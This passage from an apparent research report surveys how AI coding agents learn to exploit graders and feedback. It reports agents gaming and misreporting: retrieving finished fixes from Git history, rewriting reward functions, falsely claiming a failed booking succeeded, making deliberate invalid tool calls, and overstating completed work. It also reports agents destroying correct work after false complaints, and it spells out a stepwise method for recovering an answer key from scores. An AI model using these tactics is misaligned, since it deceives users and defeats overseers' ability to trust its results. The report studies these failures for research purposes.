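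These figures also suggest that Opus often looked up solutions it could have worked out. If 63% of its successes used a retrieved solution, about 55 of its 87.1 points came from such runs. Closing the routes lowered its score by only 14 points, so it apparently still solved about three-quarters of those tasks. Some of these successes may have come from memory or from newer packages, but Opus still does not seem to have needed most of the lookups. In training, such an episode would reward the lookup even though the model could have earned the reward honestly.

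Cursor sells a coding agent, and Jain's post recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as Cursor's own, so the company has an interest in casting doubt on public benchmarks. However, Cursor's model, Composer, had the largest drop of any model in the SWE-bench Pro comparison, a result the company is unlikely to have wanted.

### Closing the network and naming forbidden sources

Ludwig and colleagues at NVIDIA compared two ways to stop models from retrieving finished solutions. They ran three open-weight models on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Multilingual, three times each, in images with later commits already removed. Half of the runs had no network access. Separately, half had an extra instruction to work only from the repository as it stood. The instruction prohibited using upstream code, later commits, remembered solutions and local caches. The same three models judged every run,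 including their own, by majority vote.

The table gives percentages for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, in that order.

| Instructions and network | Runs that attempted a shortcut | Runs solved with the help of one | All runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, open | 61 / 85 / 90 | 36 / 64 / 72 | 81 / 88 / 90 |
| Ordinary, closed | 59 / 83 / 91 | 15 / 19 / 26 | 71 / 75 / 77 |
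| Forbidden sources named, open | 14 / 10 / 14 | 3 / 3 / 6 | 73 / 75 / 77 |
| Forbidden sources named, closed | 14 / 9 / 13 | 3 / 3 / 7 | 73 / 75 / 79 |

Closing the network barely changed how often agents tried a shortcut, but far fewer of the attempts helped. The remaining successes probably came mostly from memory, because the images contained no later commits and the agents couldn't reach the web. Naming the forbidden sources reduced the number of attempts and lowered scores to about the same level as closing the network did.

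Agents probably scored lower with the network closed because they lost access to answers, not because they also lost useful documentation. The last two rows show that once agents were avoiding shortcuts, closing the network made almost no difference to how many tasks they solved.

The instruction worked much better than the strict wording did on the SWE-bench tasks in *ImpossibleBench*. The two studies used different models. Also, an agent that obeyed in *ImpossibleBench* was bound to fail, whereas Ludwig and colleagues' agents could obey and still solve most of the tasks.

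The smallest rates in the table are uncertain. When people checked runs by the Qwen model, they agreed with the judges on 87.8% of attempts and 82.3% of successes, so a rate of 3% could be mostly judging errors. The much larger differences between ordinary and stricter instructions are less likely to be due to such errors.

On DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 original tasks, agents with ordinary instructions attempted shortcuts in 56–89% of runs, but shortcuts contributed to a solution in at most 8%. Naming the forbidden sources in the instructions reduced attempts to about 10% or less and had no consistent effect on the share of tasks solved.

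### When the history stays open during training

NIST, Cursor, and Ludwig and colleagues all tested models with fixed weights. Their results show which routes exist and that current models can already run the commands to use them. The rates they measured do not carry over to training, where each successful lookup makes the next one more likely.

Liu and colleagues trained a model of 9 billion parameters without removing the later commits from its training images. At step 10, about 5% of the agent's attempts included a Git command that reached past the old commit, and by step 200, 99% did. Such commands added 0.30 to the mean reward, on a scale where a solved task normally earns 1.

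An example shows why the lookup rate keeps climbing. Suppose honest attempts pass 40% of the time, attempts with a lookup pass 70%, and both are scored with the method of Golubev and colleagues described earlier. If one attempt in ten uses a lookup, the average reward is 0.43, which gives a lookup an average advantage of about +0.55 and an honest attempt about −0.06. Once nine in ten use a lookup, the average reward is 0.67. A lookup now gets only about +0.06, but an honest attempt gets −0.57, even though it still passes 40% of the time. The update keeps pushing the policy towards lookups until almost no honest attempts remain.

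The 99% figure counts commands rather than copied repairs, so it includes some browsing that Gui would call honest. It also comes from a single run. But harmless browsing would not easily explain the gain in reward, and the training algorithm should produce this kind of steady rise when lookups increase reward.

The team also tested fixed models with access to the Git history and the network. A 27-billion-parameter model passed 65% of 60 trials, compared with 50% when both were closed. Of its 39 successes, 19 used a leak, including 17 in which the agent found the exact repair commit in the Git log. A 9-billion-parameter model tried this much less often. But a model of that size ended up searching in nearly every attempt once training rewarded it, so a low initial rate offers little protection.

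Liu and colleagues conclude from these results that an evaluator who discovers a leak can close it and rerun the test, but a developer who discovers one after training has to retrain the policy, because it has learned to retrieve solutions. Most of the team's training tasks, which came from three open datasets, still included the later repository history.

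## What can an agent learn from test results and scores returned after earlier attempts?

An agent that cannot read the tests, the grader's code or the finished fix may still get several tries at a task. After each try, the environment returns a result, and the agent tries again with that result in its context. Programmers also work this way, and a result often shows them where they went wrong. But the result depends on the grader's answers, so it also reveals something about those answers.

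### What one result reveals

A grader that can return $m$ different results gives the agent at most $\log_2 m$ bits of information each time. The library key holds 20 yes-or-no answers, so an agent that knew nothing about the opening hours would need 20 bits to determine the key.

| What the grader returns | Most that one result can carry | What the agent learns in the library task |
|---|---|---|
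| Pass or fail | 1 bit | Whether all 20 answers are right |
| A total out of 20 | log<sub>2</sub>(21), about 4.4 bits | How many answers are right, but not which |
| A result for each test | 20 bits | The whole key, if the agent knows which date each test uses |
| The date and expected answer for one failed test | Depends on how many dates are possible | One entry of the key, even if the agent did not know the date |

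These are upper limits, and the real amount depends on what the agent already knows. A random guess at the key passes about once in a million tries, so an agent that guesses at random learns almost nothing from a fail. But suppose an agent has implemented the opening rules correctly and is unsure only whether the key treats Easter Monday as a holiday. If it submits an answer that treats the day as a holiday and fails, it learns that the key does not.

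If the agent knows the 20 dates, totals alone are enough to recover the key:

1. The agent submits a function that answers yes to every date. The total is 13, so the key contains seven noes.
2. It changes the first answer to no. If the total falls to 12, the right answer is yes. If it rises to 14, the right answer is no.
3. It restores the first answer and does the same with the second date, and so on up to the nineteenth.
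4. It works out the last answer by subtraction, because it knows how many noes there are.

The scores from the first submission and 19 single-answer changes reveal all 20 answers, so the next submission earns the reward. With only pass or fail, an agent guessing at random without repeating a guess would need about half a million submissions on average.

Changing several answers at once is faster. Suppose the agent flips its answers for dates 1, 2 and 4, then for 1, 3 and 4, then for 2, 3 and 4. From each total, it can work out how many noes that group contains. The three counts add up to an odd number only if date 4 is a no. Once the agent knows date 4, it can work out the other three answers, so three totals are enough for four answers. No method can recover every possible key from fewer than five totals, because four totals carry at most 17.6 bits of information, less than the full key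 contains.

An agent that doesn't know the dates has to find them first, perhaps by changing its answer for a whole month and watching the total. It can skip this search if the grader's message prints the failed case. If the grader reports one failed date per submission, an agent can start with a function that always answers yes, add each reported date as an exception, and pass on the eighth version after seven failures. That version special-cases the tests just as a copied answer key would, although the agent never opened a test file.

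### The same leak in machine-learning competitions

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, analysed this leak in competitions where entrants submit predicted labels and a public leaderboard shows their scores. They describe an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. The entrant submits many lists of random labels, keeps the lists that score at least half, and takes a majority vote among them for each label. Each kept list matches the true labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. After $k$ submissions scored on $n$ labels, the entrant's accuracy exceeds one half by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{k/n}$.

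This improvement appears only in the leaderboard score. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the leaderboard used 4,000 of 12,000 labels. By a rough calculation, 400 random submissions would raise accuracy on those labels to about 57%, while accuracy on the other 8,000 would stay at 50%.

Their remedy is to report a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise to repeat the old score. With a margin of two answers in the library task, changing one answer would never alter the reported total, so testing answers one at a time would reveal nothing. Honest entrants seem to lose little, since the ranking barely changed when Blum and Hardt applied a version of the rule to 1,785 real entries in a competition on the site Kaggle.

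The mathematical guarantee requires far more test data than a coding task has. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that keeping the error to 0.01 takes about a million examples. It also points out that an entrant can escape the rule by opening a new account for every submission, since a new account has no previous best. A team of agents could do the same if they shared notes but had separate score records.

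### Do language models learn from a bare score?

Gwern's bandit illustrates how a network trained with its past payoffs as an input can learn to use them. When a network improves over several attempts like this without changing its weights, the process is called in-context reinforcement learning. An ordinary language model may never have been trained to do this, so researchers have tested whether models can do it anyway.

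*Reward Is Enough* gave the model one number labelled "Reward" after each response, and included all its earlier responses and their numbers in the next prompt. In one version, the prompts alternately asked for something new and for the best response the model could build from its highest-scoring ones. GPT-4.1 improved over successive rounds at the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. It did better than it did with two established methods in which a model criticises its own work in words. The paper also reports that performance dropped when the prompts left out the reward.

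Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) doubt that scores account for most of what a model gains from seeing its earlier attempts. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (also titled *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement*), they gave a 9-billion-parameter model its earlier attempts with true, inverted, random or no scores. On two sets of programming problems and a simulated science course, the model beat independent attempts by similar margins in all four conditions, though it did slightly worse with inverted scores on the programming problems. They then tested six models on programming problems with a fixed set of earlier attempts. True scores led to better results than both kinds of false scores, and better than no earlier attempts, in only 14 of 360 model-problem pairs.

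Seeing earlier attempts mainly made the model repeat them. The share of new programs that matched an earlier one rose from 16% to 34% when the earlier programs were in the context, even without their scores. Repetition increased more for the worst of the earlier programs than for the best.

The two papers used different models and mostly different tasks, so both may be right about what they tested. The largest models Kwon and colleagues used were cheap mid-range ones, such as GPT-5-mini. With such models, a bare number seems to leak much less than it could in principle, because extracting the rest takes a deliberate scheme like the one-at-a-time method. A model can use a printed error or expected output directly.

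### Exploits that appear after a low score

Two 2024 papers, one led by Alexander Pan and the other by Jane Pan, reported reward hacking when models revise their work in response to feedback. Later that year, *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) showed that feedback can lead a model to an exploit it would almost never try otherwise. Its experiments adapted the tasks that Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues had built to reward increasingly serious gaming.

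In the main example, the user asks the model to check whether someone completed every item on a checklist before an expensive training run, and to record the answer in a file. Some items assigned to the model are unfinished, and it is too late to do them. The model earns the reward only if it makes the checklist appear complete. After a failed attempt, the researchers showed the model its reward, asked it to reflect on how to improve, and let it try again in the same conversation.

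GPT-4o-mini never found the exploit in 10,000 single attempts, but it did in 2% of 512 runs with reflection. More tries alone don't explain the difference, because with no successes in 10,000, the true rate is very probably below 0.03%, and ten independent tries would find the exploit less than 0.3% of the time. The other models, GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview, found it more often, in up to 97% of runs, although the two o1 models had only 32 runs each.

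Because the model had only two answers to choose from, a low score for the honest one was enough to identify the answer that would earn the reward. The request to reflect may also have contributed, since the comparison with single attempts changed both the feedback and the request at once. Because the honest answer could never earn the reward, the rates don't show how often a model would abandon honest work that might have succeeded. Even with reflection, neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o-mini found the most serious exploit, which was to rewrite the function that computed its reward.

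The researchers then used such attempts to train GPT-4o-mini on up to four tasks in sequence. The first task rewarded agreement with a user's philosophical views. On each task, they collected the attempts that scored above a threshold and fine-tuned the model on them before moving to the next. One version of the training used independent attempts, and the other allowed up to five attempts with reflection within the same budget of generated text.

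With independent attempts, two of three runs ended after the second task because the model produced too few successes to continue, and no run led to tampering with the reward function. With reflection, two of three runs produced a model that occasionally rewrote its reward function on a final task it had not trained on. It did this on its first attempt, before receiving any score. The training set contained only the successful attempts, so the model learned to game the task without first seeing a low score.

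This part of the evidence comes from only three runs of each kind with one small model, and McKee-Reid and colleagues caution against drawing conclusions about full-scale training. Every success in their data was also an exploit, whereas most successes in ordinary training would probably be legitimate.

### Correct programs bent to fit false results

*COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to incorrect feedback. A model writes a program for a contest problem, sees one of the public tests that the program failed, and revises the program, for up to eight rounds. A separate set of hidden tests determines the reward. For each of 184 problems, the researchers made two public tests wrong by swapping their expected outputs.

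All six models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved fewer problems by the end than on the first attempt. In one example, a program passed every hidden test, but after the model revised it to satisfy a false test, it failed most of the hidden ones. Claude kept getting worse from round to round. GPT-5 often changed its program to fit a false test and changed it back when it next received a true one.

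Most models rarely hard-coded the false answer. More often, the false test seems to have led them to reinterpret the problem and solve a different one, which accounted for 40–70% of their errors.

Chen and colleagues call all of this in-context reward hacking. The name does not fit this report's definition well, because the hidden tests set the reward and a model that followed a false test usually lost some reward. The models may also have believed the tests in good faith. The experiment does show that a returned result can lead a model to reinterpret a task description it had understood correctly.

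Reinforcement learning made the models more likely to revise a program to fit an incorrect test. The researchers used GPT-5 to identify these revisions, and its classifications matched their own in 47 of 50 cases.

| Model | Before training | After training with accurate feedback | After training with some false feedback too |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 8B | 61 | 196 | 119 |
| Qwen3 8B | 229 | 855 | 85 |

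These are counts of revisions, so a model that switches back and forth on one problem adds to the count repeatedly. The pattern still makes sense, because when feedback is nearly always accurate, training rewards following it and does little to teach the model to question it. The training that included false feedback used the same hidden-test reward, so it rewarded a model for keeping a correct program despite that feedback.

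With that extra training, Qwen3 solved 50.5% of the altered problems after eight rounds, 2.8 points more than on its first attempts. Without the training, its score fell from 47.0% to 41.4%. But the model with the extra training did slightly worse on LiveCodeBench, where the feedback was accurate. Chen and colleagues suggest that it had become too cautious about accepting corrections.

### Results from earlier runs

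Results can also reach an agent through files that earlier runs left behind. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes agents that worked in folders containing results from previous evaluations. They listed the folder, opened the result files, found the expected answer for their own case and copied it. They scored 47 out of 47 on a set of contract-analysis tasks, compared with 68.1% in a clean sandbox without tools. Some of that difference could come from losing the tools, but one agent wrote in its reasoning that it would output the exact expected text.

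*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play ten games of the word puzzle Wordle in a row. The models had a memory of earlier games and could access a hidden copy of the solution. Two of the five models never used the copy. The other three often played several games, winning some and losing others, before they found it. After using it once, they almost always used it again. The paper calls hacking "addictive", but a simpler explanation is that a model that remembers where the solution is doesn't need to search for it again.

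### Shortcuts that other agents have used

An agent in a team may see which of the other agents' programs the grader accepted. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small open-weight models until they regularly exploited a weak test program. The researchers then gave other models several of the programs that had passed, written for different tasks, as references.

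The trick that spread most easily between models was a configuration file that made the test program report failures as passes. Given ten references from the model that used it, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 84.9% of its submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5%, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. The file looked like an ordinary part of a test setup, which may explain why it spread more easily than a bare command to exit early.

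Returning failed test results increased the spread of cheating in some models. When GPT-5.5's first submission failed and the researchers let it revise after seeing the error report, it cheated in 14.5% of cases with three references and 24.9% with ten. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 0.4% because they cover only tasks the model had first failed, and it had several chances to cheat. In a related experiment, other models that received the same kind of feedback along with a plan from an honest planner almost never cheated. Failure seems to have made models more likely to use the trick if they had already seen it.

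Hu and colleagues also give a condition for a trick to spread along a chain of agents, each learning from the passing programs of the one before. Suppose a small share $x$ of the passing programs contain the trick, and each agent sees $k$ of them. The chance of seeing one tricked program is then about $kx$. If the agent copies it with probability $\theta_1$, it produces about $kx\theta_1$ tricked passes per attempt. Its honest pass rate is $u_0$, so the next share is about:

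$$x_{\text{next}} \approx \frac{k\,\theta_1}{u_0}\,x$$

Suppose each agent sees five programs and copies a trick 10% of the time. If agents solve 90% of tasks honestly, the multiplier is 0.56 and the trick dies out. If they solve 30% honestly, the multiplier is 1.67 and the trick spreads, because fewer of the programs each agent sees are honest.

### Is a shortcut copied because it works or because it was accepted?

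The figures of 94% and 4% reported in Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026) come from a separate study, Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026). Vaid used *ImpossibleBench* contest problems with one false test. The rules forbade special-casing and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Teams worked over three rounds, with a shared record of the code each member had submitted in the previous round. The record labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

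That comparison exaggerates the effect of seeing a cheat, because agents saw accepted cheats on problems where a teammate had already managed to cheat, and those problems may have been easier to cheat on. When Vaid planted the records instead, a single accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate the most, from 9% to 86%. GPT-5.6 Luna's rate rose from 44% to 96%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%, so the effect is still very large. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

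An accepted cheat gives an agent a working method and evidence that the grader will reward it. Vaid separated the two in experiments with GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents saw both the "accepted" label and a sentence explaining that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, 81 of 84 cheated. Without the label, 74 cheated, and without the sentence, 68 did. In a separate experiment with neither, 54 cheated. The agents could run the visible tests themselves, so they learned little from the label about whether the code passed. They mainly learned the scoring rule from the label and the sentence.

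The sentence seemed to have an effect even without an example. Of 68 agents that worked alone and had read it, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had seen neither the sentence nor any earlier work. Rejection gave only partial protection. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one still cheated. Agents also copied 72 of 84 cheats that were presented as their own earlier accepted attempts. An agent retrying alone may therefore face much the same temptation as one in a team.

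The effect of seeing an accepted cheat mostly stayed within the conversation. Agents that had seen one cheated on 70% of new problems with an empty record, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated on 39% of problems if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not. These experiments didn't change any model weights, so they don't show what would happen if accepted cheats became training data.

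Vaid's study appeared on 23 November 2026, and no replication attempt seems to have followed by early December. It ranks models differently from Hu and colleagues, who found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied tricks readily and GPT-5.5 rarely did. The studies used different model versions, instructions and kinds of cheat, so neither ranking reliably shows how a company's models behave in general.

### What feedback adds to honest work

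Feedback between attempts also helps agents solve problems honestly. After Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with accurate feedback, it solved 26.8% of LiveCodeBench problems on its first attempt and 34.9% after three rounds of revision. These scores came from hidden tests, so the model could not have improved them by hard-coding the failed cases it had seen. There was no comparison with revisions made without feedback, so some of the gain may come from extra time to think. In *ImpossibleBench*, repeated submissions brought a smaller honest gain of about three points, and cheating on the altered tasks rose by five points.

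The results that help an honest agent most often leak the most grading information too. A programmer who sees a score of 19 out of 20 learns that the library function has a fault somewhere. A message that 24 December should give "no" points to a missing holiday rule, but it also gives the programmer an answer to copy. In training, Chen and colleagues reduce this conflict by returning detailed results only from tests that do not count towards the reward.

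## Does feedback from people during a conversation reveal how the agent is being scored?

When the person talking to the agent also rates the whole conversation, their replies are evidence about the coming rating. The agent sees comments such as "that's wrong" or "perfect, thanks" before choosing its next action. A test program, by contrast, returns the same result for the same code, regardless of how politely the agent presents it.

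The agent can influence the rating a person gives through what it says as well as through its work. A single message from that person often mixes grading information with the task itself. For example, the library's user might write that the function should cover the reading room too, which extends the task description. If the user adds that this is the third mistake today, the agent learns little about opening hours but something about the rating.

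Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will rate it, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. Ordinary users, and annotators who converse with the model, reveal information that it can use to adapt to each person.

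### A complaint in two turns

Suppose a developer scores the library task by the user's rating at the end of the conversation, with 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 otherwise. The agent delivers its function. The user replies that it is wrong, because it shows the library closed on Easter Monday. The complaint is right if the written rules are out of date, and wrong if the user has misremembered. The agent can change the function and apologise, or keep it and point to the rules. These are invented chances of a thumbs-up:

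| | Agent changes the function | Agent keeps it and explains |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint is right | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Complaint is wrong | 0.7 | 0.4 |

A user with a mistaken complaint often likes the apology and won't discover the error until Easter. If $q$ is the probability that the complaint is right, agreeing raises the expected score by:

$$0.8q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.5q$$

This difference is positive for every $q$, so the policy gains nothing by checking who is right. If the grader had access to the real opening hours, the difference would be $2q - 1$, and agreeing would score higher only if the complaint was more likely right than wrong.

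Training would reinforce the habit. If the complaint is wrong and five of ten runs agree with it, the scoring method of Golubev and colleagues gives those five an average advantage of about +0.3, and the five that keep the correct function about −0.3.

More reasonable users would only partly solve the problem. If a good explanation persuaded mistaken users 80% of the time, keeping the function would be the better reply to a wrong complaint. But agreeing would still have the higher expected score unless the policy assigned a probability of at least about 89% to the complaint being wrong, because refusing a justified complaint scores so poorly.

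### Ratings that never enter the context

Many ratings affect a model only through the weight update, and neither the rater nor the rating appears in the model's input. This training can still teach a model to produce responses that please its graders.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. The reward for answers came from models of human judgement, one trained on evaluations of similar answers and the other on general preferences between chatbots. Programs were rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, because the researchers had noticed that people checking programs usually wrote only two or three simple tests. Human evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

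| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong work that people accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. The trained models fabricated more convincing evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read. Their incorrect programs could also pass all the unseen tests that an evaluator wrote on the spot. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models misled people far less often. This fits Christiano's argument that a policy can learn what graders tend to accept without seeing a grader. But the models learned how people check answers in general, and could not adjust to the person judging a particular answer.

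User ratings also contributed to the best-known failure of this kind in a commercial product. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic: it flattered users and endorsed their views, doubts and impulses. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift.

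OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that isolated the ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and reported that remembered information about a user sometimes made sycophancy worse. Memory is part of the context, so the model may have learned from ratings to agree with users, then used memory to work out what a particular user wanted to hear. OpenAI's account doesn't establish this. Ratings also misled the company's reviewers. Users in a small trial liked the update, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

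Sycophancy need not come from ratings. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open model families after each stage of training. Training on human or model preferences increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. In most cases, the models were already about as sycophantic before this training, when they had only learned from example answers. On the benchmark closest to the library complaint, in which a user disputes a correct answer, preference training made two of the three families less likely to give in. The largest later increase, 11.7 points on a test of agreement with users' opinions, came after reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers.

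These models learned from fixed preference data rather than live thumbs-up ratings, so the study does not contradict OpenAI's account. But given the study's results, an agent giving in to a false complaint is poor evidence that ratings taught it to do so.

### Adapting to the user

Williams and colleagues tested whether a model would treat people differently based on what it could read about them. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked a chatbot therapist about harmful urges such as drug use or theft. Most users rewarded sound advice, but a minority rewarded encouragement of the urges.

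Even when only 2% of users were in that minority, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It recognised them from background details. In the main version, these details implied that the users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the model still targeted these users when the details did not imply this. The model had learned which cues predicted a rating, much as the network in Gwern's example learns which payoffs predict a swap. Here, though, the cues were descriptions of the user rather than reactions to the model's previous reply.

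In another setting, the model tried to book travel for a user, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Admitting the error usually brought a bad rating. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the lying stopped, but the trained model began to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

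All these users were simulated, mostly by the same small model that the researchers were training, and they rated some harmful replies higher than most real people would. The experiment shows that training can produce targeting if some users reward bad behaviour, but it doesn't measure how many real users do. Ordinary tests could easily miss such targeting. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original on general sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks.

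Meta has trained a chatbot on reactions from real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that predicts whether a reply will receive a heart, which users gave to about 0.1% of messages. Giving this prediction more weight in training raised the rate of hearts by up to 28% in a live trial. It also raised the share of messages containing "bye" from 0.72% to 2.8%. Users often gave hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model had begun to say goodbye even when the user wasn't leaving.

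The reward model's input included up to ten earlier turns, which the policy could also read. A user's warmth or irritation could therefore affect both the predicted reward and the policy's reply. Han and colleagues did not test whether the policy used such cues. It could have learned that "bye" earns hearts, and so added needless goodbyes, without using any information about the user.

### Coding agents that learn from live users

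Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on its users' responses. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours in which the company releases a version, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the weights and checks the new version before releasing it. In a live comparison, the method increased the rate at which the agent's edits stayed in the codebase by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

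In such a system, a user's follow-up message can help score the agent's previous reply, and the agent also sees it when writing the next one. An agent that has just received a complaint has evidence about how this user judges its work, and it may be able to avoid another complaint by fixing the fault or by placating the user. The rise in lasting edits suggests that at least some of Composer's improvement was real.

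Jackson and colleagues report two exploits by Cursor's model Composer. The training system at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make an invalid call on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, which avoided a negative reward. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward could not penalise code Composer had not written. Cursor then counted invalid calls as failures and changed the reward for edits.

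Neither exploit required Composer to interpret a user's reaction. The first used a gap in data collection and the second used a flaw in the reward formula, and Composer could have learned both from the weight updates alone. The second would be hard to notice from one conversation, because a careful programmer would often ask a clarifying question too.

### Simulated users

Developers also use language models to play the user, since few people would take part in thousands of training episodes. The model needs instructions about what the user wants, and those instructions may contain grading information. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), for instance, describes building simulated users from recorded sessions to test coding agents, and generating their replies from the original user's intentions, criteria and conditions. If a developer trained an agent with such a simulated user and scored it by the same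 criteria, the agent might learn those criteria by asking the user a well-chosen question.

*LOGIGEN* (2026) describes a possible example from customer-service tasks. The agent talks to a simulated user and changes records in a database, and the reward depends on how closely the database matches a stored target. The simulated user works from a description of the task and does not give the score. The researchers trained one agent with a simulated user whose replies were highly predictable and another with a more varied version of it.

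The agent with the predictable user earned more reward during training. In tests with GPT-4.1 as the user, its score on retail tasks peaked after 600–700 training steps and then fell sharply, although it still did well with its original simulator. The other agent earned less in training, but its score with GPT-4.1 did not decline. The paper attributes the difference to agents learning phrasings that get extra hints or favourable replies. The agent might instead have grown used to one way of talking, and the scores alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

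### What coding agents do after a complaint

In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) created a situation much like the library complaint. Their 365 tasks began with correct work, followed by a message or other input that falsely blamed the work for a later problem. The agent could find records supporting the work but could not reach the evidence that would settle whether it had caused the problem. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for that evidence. In one case, an infrastructure manager blamed a website's security certificate settings for a fault. The agent recognised that removing the settings would take down the secure site, but removed them anyway.

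Of 14 models running in Claude Code, the worst damaged correct work in 60% of runs. Stronger models often did so after finding the evidence that supported the work. Nobody rated the conversations, and the researchers did not vary how the models had been trained, so the models may have given way because they deferred to authority or were generally inclined to edit. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) describes a similar tendency in coding agents to keep changing code when no change is needed.

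Records of real use are also hard to trace back to training. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports a study in which the research organisation Transluce examined 8,600 coding sessions. Transluce used a language model to look for cases where the agent overstated how complete or well tested its work was. Severe cases appeared in 1.8% of the sessions from a public collection and 0.1% of those from Transluce's own staff. The published summary's figure of around 2% therefore describes the public sessions, and the combined rate is about 1%.

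An agent might well overstate its success because it was trained to win good ratings, but it might also have learned to do so from its pretraining text or from graders that believed its reports. Transluce observed finished models and did not compare versions trained with and without user ratings. The users' reactions in the transcripts were also hard to interpret because, as Transluce notes, some sessions ended early and some users withdrew their complaints.

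For coding agents, there is much less direct evidence for this channel than for tests. Researchers have hidden test files, planted false values in them and measured how agents' behaviour changed. But no published study appears to have trained a coding agent on users' ratings both with and without the users' earlier reactions in its context. That experiment would be equivalent to removing the reward from the bandit network's input.

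### Is responding to users a problem at all?

Responding to users' reactions is a large part of an assistant's job. The library's user probably knows its opening hours better than the agent does, and an agent that ignored complaints to avoid learning about its score would be useless. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses follow-up messages as training data because they often show that a reply was wrong or missed the point, and models often improve their work after reading them. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) also reports gains from training on users' own comments, and recommends training deployed models this way continuously.

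This reply is convincing when the user's approval is the goal, or close to it. If someone asks for a shorter answer and is pleased to get one, the answer that earns a good rating also completes the task. The reply is also convincing when a complaint contains new information. It is less convincing when the user says only "that's wrong." *Not One Belief* (2026) found that such challenges led models to abandon correct answers but not to repair wrong ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that they can prompt useful corrections if the model can reason before it answers. A complaint may therefore help an agent that rechecks its work and harm one that gives in immediately.

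Jackson and colleagues' argument for user feedback is weakest when users cannot judge what they are rating. They argue that real users are harder to fool than a benchmark because they are trying to get things done, and that a reward that truly captures what users want can only improve the model. But the travellers in the booking experiment could not see the failed tool call, and the person who asked for the library function may not read the code. Composer's users usually respond within an hour of an edit, which is long enough to notice that a program crashes but not that it gives the wrong answer on Easter Monday.

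## Do leaky training environments teach models to look for the grader when nothing leaks?

The agent that Liu and colleagues trained learned to search repository history because the search kept finding the answer. If that habit depends on the leaks, a developer can largely undo it by cleaning the environments and training further. It would be harder to undo if the model had learned to look for leaks everywhere, or to work out what its grader wants. The claim that leaky environments have this lasting effect has four steps:

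1. During training, the model exploits a leak.
2. The reward makes the exploit more frequent.
3. The model starts searching for leaks in other environments, including clean ones.
4. The model forms beliefs about its grader and acts on them, even when nothing in its context describes the grader.

Several experiments show the first two steps, although some models never start exploiting an available loophole. Researchers have also observed the behaviour described in the last two steps, but nobody appears to have shown that leaks in particular caused it.

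### Why a search might outlast the leaks

An agent can't tell whether a repository contains the finished fix until it has looked. Suppose a share $\ell$ of training environments contain it, an agent that finds it always passes, and honest work passes with probability $p$. If a search costs $c$ in expected reward, because it uses up steps, then searching changes the expected reward by:

$$\ell(1-p) - c$$

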